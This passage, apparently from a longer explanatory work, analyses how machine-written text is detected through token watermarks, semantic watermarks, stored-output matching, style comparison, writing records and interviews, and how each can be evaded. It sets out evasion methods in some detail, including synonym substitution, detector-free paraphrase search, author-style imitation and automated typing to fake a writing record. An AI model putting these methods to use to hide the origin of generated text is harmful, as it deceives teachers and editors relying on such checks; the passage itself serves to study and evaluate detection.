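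The simplest design comes from Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At each position, the key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. The generator adds a fixed amount δ to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ. Suppose "overcast" is green, "grey" is red, each has a 50% probability and δ is 2. The odds of "overcast" rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, so its probability rises to 88%. The next time the same choice comes up, "overcast" may be red if the preceding tokens are different.

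When one word is almost certain, the key has little effect. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Mathematica" is red and every alternative is green, its probability falls only to 99.3%.

To test a text, the key holder rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, give the test as

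z = (H − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where H is the number of green tokens, n is the number of tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. People don't know the lists, so they use green tokens only as often as chance predicts, and their texts have an average z of 0. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 120 gives a z of 2.8, which chance would produce about once in 400 texts.

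The table shows how the evidence grows with length if a marked text averages 60% green tokens. The threshold is a z of 2.33, which corresponds to a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%.

| Tokens | Green tokens expected in human text | Average in marked text | Average z | Detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | 70% |
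| 400 | 200 | 240 | 4.0 | 96% |

This false positive rate follows from the randomness of the key, not from a sample of human essays. A limited vocabulary can lead other detectors to flag a non-native speaker's essay as machine-written, but it shouldn't raise this rate.

Green lists slightly distort the model's word choices. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this by choosing each word through a tournament. In a simple version, the generator draws two candidate words with its usual probabilities, the key assigns each word a 0 or a 1, and the word with the higher number wins, with ties broken at random. Averaged over many keys, each word is chosen as often as it would be without the watermark. But when the two candidates differ, the winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time instead of half, and the detector looks for that excess. When both candidates are the same word, as they nearly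 always are after "Principia", the choice gives the detector no signal.

### Which companies mark their text

Many texts now carry a watermark because the EU's AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to mark generated content in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the marking applies worldwide and covers models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Some older models may not mark text reliably if the user changes settings such as the temperature. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, OpenAI planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool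 Codex only in the EU. Developers elsewhere can switch the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) report in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024.

Most teachers and editors can't yet run the tests. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations, including educational ones, and OpenAI offers its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Each company has its own key, so an operator would have to run a separate test for each provider, and each test would add some false accusations.

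An attacker can avoid a watermark by using a model that doesn't add one. People who run an open model on their own computers can also switch off any watermark in the sampling code. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Do the marks survive a rewrite?

Nobody outside the companies can fully test the watermarks in use, so Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected the watermark in 39% of unedited 200-token passages from each model, and in 59% and 56% of 400-token passages. On program code, detection was close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57. Code leaves the model few choices, and between 25% and 31% of the samples were identical with and without the watermark. They used a simple average as their detector, and the trained detector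 that Google also released might do better.

OpenAI reports higher rates for its method, textGrain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector identified about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones on subjects such as psychology. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* notes that the rates were much lower for mathematics and recipes. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), the method combines the randomness of green lists with an older technique that preserves the model's word probabilities. It also reduces repetition, but its mark is harder for the key holder to detect.

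Editing a word weakens a mark beyond that word, because each word also helps determine the lists for the words after it. Suppose an attacker replaces a random quarter of the tokens in one of the 400-token texts from the earlier table. If each list depends on one preceding token, a token counts as evidence only when it and its predecessor survive, which happens 56% of the time. The average z falls from 4.0 to 2.25 and the detection rate from 96% to 47%. If each list depends on four preceding tokens, five tokens in a row have to survive, and the detection rate falls to 8%.

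In OpenAI's tests, replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%, a similarly steep fall. Synonyms also hide texts from likelihood-based detectors. Binoculars, for example, caught only 30% after Shill and Nandi's synonym attack. If the 30% and 17% applied to the same texts and the misses were independent, flagging every text caught by either method would catch 42%. The second layer would help, but an attacker could weaken both with the same edit.

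Paraphrasing damages watermarks even more. Cheng and colleagues' guided paraphrases hid most marked texts from two watermark detectors, although the attack did not use either detector. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word removes its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues describe a tool for removing the Claude watermark that received over 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, without any published evidence that it worked.

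A watermark would add the most protection against attacks that only change the generator's instructions, at least until the attacker also edits the output. Claude picked every word of Galat and Rizoiu's old-fashioned and narrated texts, so a watermarked version of the model should leave its pattern in texts like these.

### Marks on human writing

A watermark detector's false positives on text that no watermarked model has touched should be independent of a wording-based detector's. If each layer has an FPR of 5%, the "all" rule, which flags a text only when both layers do, would therefore flag 0.25% of human texts.

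This calculation fails when people run their own writing through a model that watermarks its output. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press office using Claude to clean up or translate its own release could add an AI watermark to it. Anthropic expects that correcting grammar and punctuation will often leave too few of Claude's choices to detect, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude picks every word. The watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A wording-based detector may well flag the same translation, so requiring both flags would give its author little protection.

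### Marking the meaning of sentences

Since paraphrasing replaces words, some researchers watermark the meaning of sentences. In k-SemStamp, the provider divides the space of sentence embeddings into eight regions. The key and the previous sentence's region determine which two regions are valid for the next sentence, and the generator redrafts that sentence until its embedding falls in one of them. In a human text of 12 sentences, about three would land in valid regions by chance, so nine would be strong evidence of the watermark. A reworded sentence should usually stay in its region.

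Diaa and colleagues found two more ways to break such a mark. Moving a sentence gives it a new predecessor, so the detector checks it against the wrong regions. Splitting or merging sentences changes what the detector measures. Their attack combines both with rewording. A small language model generates several versions of the next sentence, and a program keeps the one whose embedding is farthest from the original sentence's. The attacker uses a public embedding model and needs neither the key nor the detector. Across four schemes, at a 5% false positive rate, the attack removed the mark from between 33% and 48% of documents while keeping at least 90% of the content, as judged by a language model.

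They then repaired k-SemStamp. Their version, k-SwordStamp, uses the same valid regions throughout a text, so sentence order no longer matters. It drafts 64 candidates at a time and keeps the one deepest inside a valid region. It also marks shorter units, split where the meaning changes, so full stops matter less. The table gives the share of documents that evaded detection and passed the content check.

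| Attack | k-SemStamp | k-SwordStamp |
|---|---|---|
| DIPPER's paraphrases | 30% | 5% |
| Rewriting without access to the detector | 33% | 11% |
| Rewriting with the detector and secret key | 52% to 66% | 19% to 40% |

The ranges in the last row cover different amounts of searching by the attacker. With the most searching, 85% of the rewrites evaded k-SwordStamp, the improved watermark, but fewer than half of those kept enough of the content.

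That attacker held the provider's secret key, which is far more than a member of the public would get from a detector's yes-or-no verdicts. However, a 5% false positive rate is lenient. At 1%, the attack without access succeeded on 21% of k-SwordStamp's documents. The tests covered only English news passages of up to about 256 tokens from one model. The better protection also required the generator to draft about 107 candidates per sentence instead of five, and it lowered the average quality score from 80.6% to 76.2%.

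No improvement of this kind can withstand every attacker. Diaa and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that an attacker can eventually remove the watermark by repeatedly making small changes to the text. The attacker must be able to judge the text's quality reliably and propose changes with a reasonable chance of preserving it, and repeated changes must let the attacker move quickly among all the good versions of the text. The proof also assumes enough time, so it doesn't establish that a student could do this in an evening.

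### Matching a text against stored outputs

A provider could also keep everything its model generates and check a suspicious text against that collection, as a plagiarism checker compares a text with known sources.

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues, who built the paraphraser DIPPER, proposed that a language model's provider store its outputs and compare submitted texts with them. The provider flags a text if its meaning or vocabulary is similar enough to that of the closest stored output. With a store of 15 million outputs, the method detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate. An ordinary paraphrase changes how predictable the words are but keeps the meaning, so it can evade a likelihood-based detector and still match its source.

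To avoid matching the provider's stored copy, an attacker has to change the text's content or dilute it with other material. The attacker could also ask for many short fragments and assemble them in a new order, or have a second model rewrite the text repeatedly until the similarity falls. Each of these steps risks changing what the text says. Prompting for an unusual style wouldn't help, because the provider would have stored the output in that style.

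Comparing a document with more stored outputs requires a stricter match threshold. If the comparisons are independent, keeping the overall FPR at 1% with 15 million stored outputs requires that each comparison between unrelated texts have at most about a 1 in 1.5 billion chance of a false match. With a thousand times as many outputs, the limit is about 1 in 1.5 trillion. Common homework questions make the limit harder to meet, since the store may hold thousands of answers to the question an honest student is answering.

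Storage need not be a serious obstacle. An embedding of 384 numbers, at four bytes each, takes about 1.5 kilobytes, so 15 million of them would fit in 23 gigabytes. Privacy is a harder problem. People use chatbots for medical questions, legal letters and private messages, and may expect to be able to delete those conversations. A public search tool could also let anyone who guessed the approximate contents of a confidential text find out that it came from the chatbot. Limiting searches to long texts and trusted organisations would reduce the risk, but would also leave most teachers without access.

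The provider would have to store what users paste in as well as what the model returns. Otherwise, if a student asked a chatbot to correct the grammar of a finished essay, the submitted essay would match the model's stored output, with nothing to show that most of it existed beforehand. An attacker could exploit the stored prompts, though, by generating an essay with one model and pasting it into another.

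Like a watermark, a store of generated text covers only the output of the provider that keeps it. Nobody has a complete record of what people generate with open models on their own computers. If an attacker drafts a document with a hosted model and rewords it with an open one, the store will contain only the draft.

### Comparing several documents by one author

An operator without a provider's help may still have other texts from the same person, such as earlier essays kept by a school or a posting history kept by a website. Averaging a detector's scores over all these texts partly cancels out random differences between documents.

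Suppose a rewriting program leaves a source's documents scoring only 0.3 standard deviations above the human average. If the documents are independent and their scores are averaged, the gap, measured in standard deviations of that average, grows with the square root of the number of documents. At a 1% FPR, a detector would catch 2% of such sources from one document each, 8% from ten, 42% from 50 and 75% from 100. Chakraborty and colleagues predict this kind of growth in their many-samples argument.

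*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) tests both the averaging and StyleDetect, a detector that measures style. StyleDetect uses a neural network trained to place texts by the same author close together, whatever their subject. It compares a new text with 100 known machine texts. The table gives AUROCs for Reddit comments generated by three language models and then rewritten by various programs.

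| Rewriting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler, a program that imitates an author | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Training a generator to evade Fast-DetectGPT lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35 and Binoculars' from 0.66 to 0.34, but StyleDetect's only from 0.97 to 0.96. An attack that defeats detectors based on predictable wording can therefore leave the model's style recognisable. TinyStyler, by contrast, hid some of the style but made the text more predictable, so an attacker facing both kinds of detector would have to satisfy conflicting demands.

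StyleDetect had an advantage in this test because its 100 examples came from the same models as the comments. But a similar detector that compared meaning instead of style averaged only 0.73 with the same examples, so the examples alone don't explain the result. These scores are AUROCs, which don't measure detection rates at a strict threshold.

### An attack that imitates a particular person

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built an attack that targets style as well as wording. They used a language model to paraphrase human comments, then trained a second model to recover each original from its paraphrase and other writing by the same person. They also trained a classifier to detect the second model's output, and trained that model to evade it. To disguise a machine-written text, the model rewrites it three times in the style of a chosen author, using 16 examples of their writing.

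On single documents, this attack kept all nine detectors near chance, including the three based on style. The table shows roughly how many documents the most successful detector needed to recognise a source. The measure was AUROC restricted to false positive rates of at most 1%.

| Attack and type of text | Documents before detection recovered |
|---|---|
| Generator trained against Fast-DetectGPT, Reddit | about 5 |
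| Imitation of an author, blog posts | about 5 |
| Imitation of an author, Reddit | more than 50 |

The documents were short. Fifty of the Reddit comments total about 2,900 tokens, perhaps as much as four or five school essays, and five of the blog passages total about 520. Five essays still might not be enough to catch the attack, because passages within one essay aren't independent.

The rewrites had an average embedding similarity of 0.85 to the originals, compared with 0.93 for ordinary paraphrases. Some also contained spelling mistakes that looked deliberate, such as "consistancy" in a product review. Such mistakes might go unnoticed on Reddit but would lower an essay's grade.

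A school can also check whether a new essay matches the style of the student's earlier ones. A student could get around this check by giving the rewriting program those same essays as examples. An honest student can also fail it after learning to write better, changing subject or getting help from a tutor. Supervised exam essays would be harder to contaminate with machine writing, but people write differently under time pressure.

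Averaging over documents is most useful when someone regularly uses a generator. If only one essay in ten is machine-written, the operator needs about a hundred times as many essays as if all of them were. Even then, the result would indicate only that the student had probably used a generator, not for which essays.

### Records of how someone wrote a text

A word processor can save successive versions of a document, and other software can record every keystroke and its time. An essay pasted in all at once looks different in such a record from one written over several evenings, with deletions and rearranged paragraphs. Rewriting the finished text does not change this evidence, so an attacker who used guided paraphrasing to evade every wording-based detector would still have to explain where the text came from.

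The easiest way to fake a record of the writing process is to retype the generated essay, which takes 20 minutes for 800 words at 40 words a minute. Straight copying should leave fewer long pauses and major revisions than composing, so a careful attacker would also add some false starts. A program could automate this by asking a language model for an outline and several rough drafts, then typing them out with irregular pauses. The record shows when text entered the document but can't establish who thought of it. Software that locks the computer during writing makes automatic typing harder, but a student can still copy from a phone.

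The detector benchmarks contain finished texts without records of how they were written, so their false positive rates don't apply here. A fair test would need honest writers with varied habits, people copying generated essays by hand, and programs built to imitate the writing behavior the software classifies as normal. Without these programs, the test would omit attacks designed to evade the software, which is the same weakness found in detector tests that use only old paraphrasers.

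Honest writers may have odd records too. Someone who drafts on paper, dictates, or writes in a different program may paste in a complete essay. Students who use assistive technology may have unusual typing patterns. The records also reveal when people work and what they delete. Asking for a draft only after a detector flags an essay collects less private information, but it penalises students who didn't know to keep one.

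### Questioning the author

A teacher can ask a student to explain an argument, define an unusual word or say why a source matters. As with a writing record, rewording the essay doesn't help an attacker pass. The attacker has to study the text well enough to discuss it, which is possible but takes effort and may teach the student some of what the assignment was meant to teach. An honest author may also do badly because of nerves, poor spoken English or a gap of several weeks since writing.

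How useful interviews are depends on which students the teacher interviews. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, a detector flagged 74 machine essays and nine human ones. Suppose that 60% of students who submitted machine essays would fail a 15-minute interview, as would 10% of honest students (both rates are invented). Interviewing only the flagged students would take about 21 hours. About 44 students who submitted machine essays would fail, along with about one honest student. So 98% of the students who failed would have submitted machine essays, compared with 89% of those the detector flagged.

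Interviews limited to flagged students can't catch anyone the detector missed. After an attack like StealthRL, the detector would flag only two or three of the machine essays, so the teacher would question mostly honest students. The teacher could instead interview 100 students chosen at random, which would take 25 hours. Six of the ten who submitted machine essays would fail, but so would nine of the 90 honest students. Failing a random interview would therefore be a poor basis for an accusation, though the prospect of an interview might discourage some students from submitting work they don't understand.
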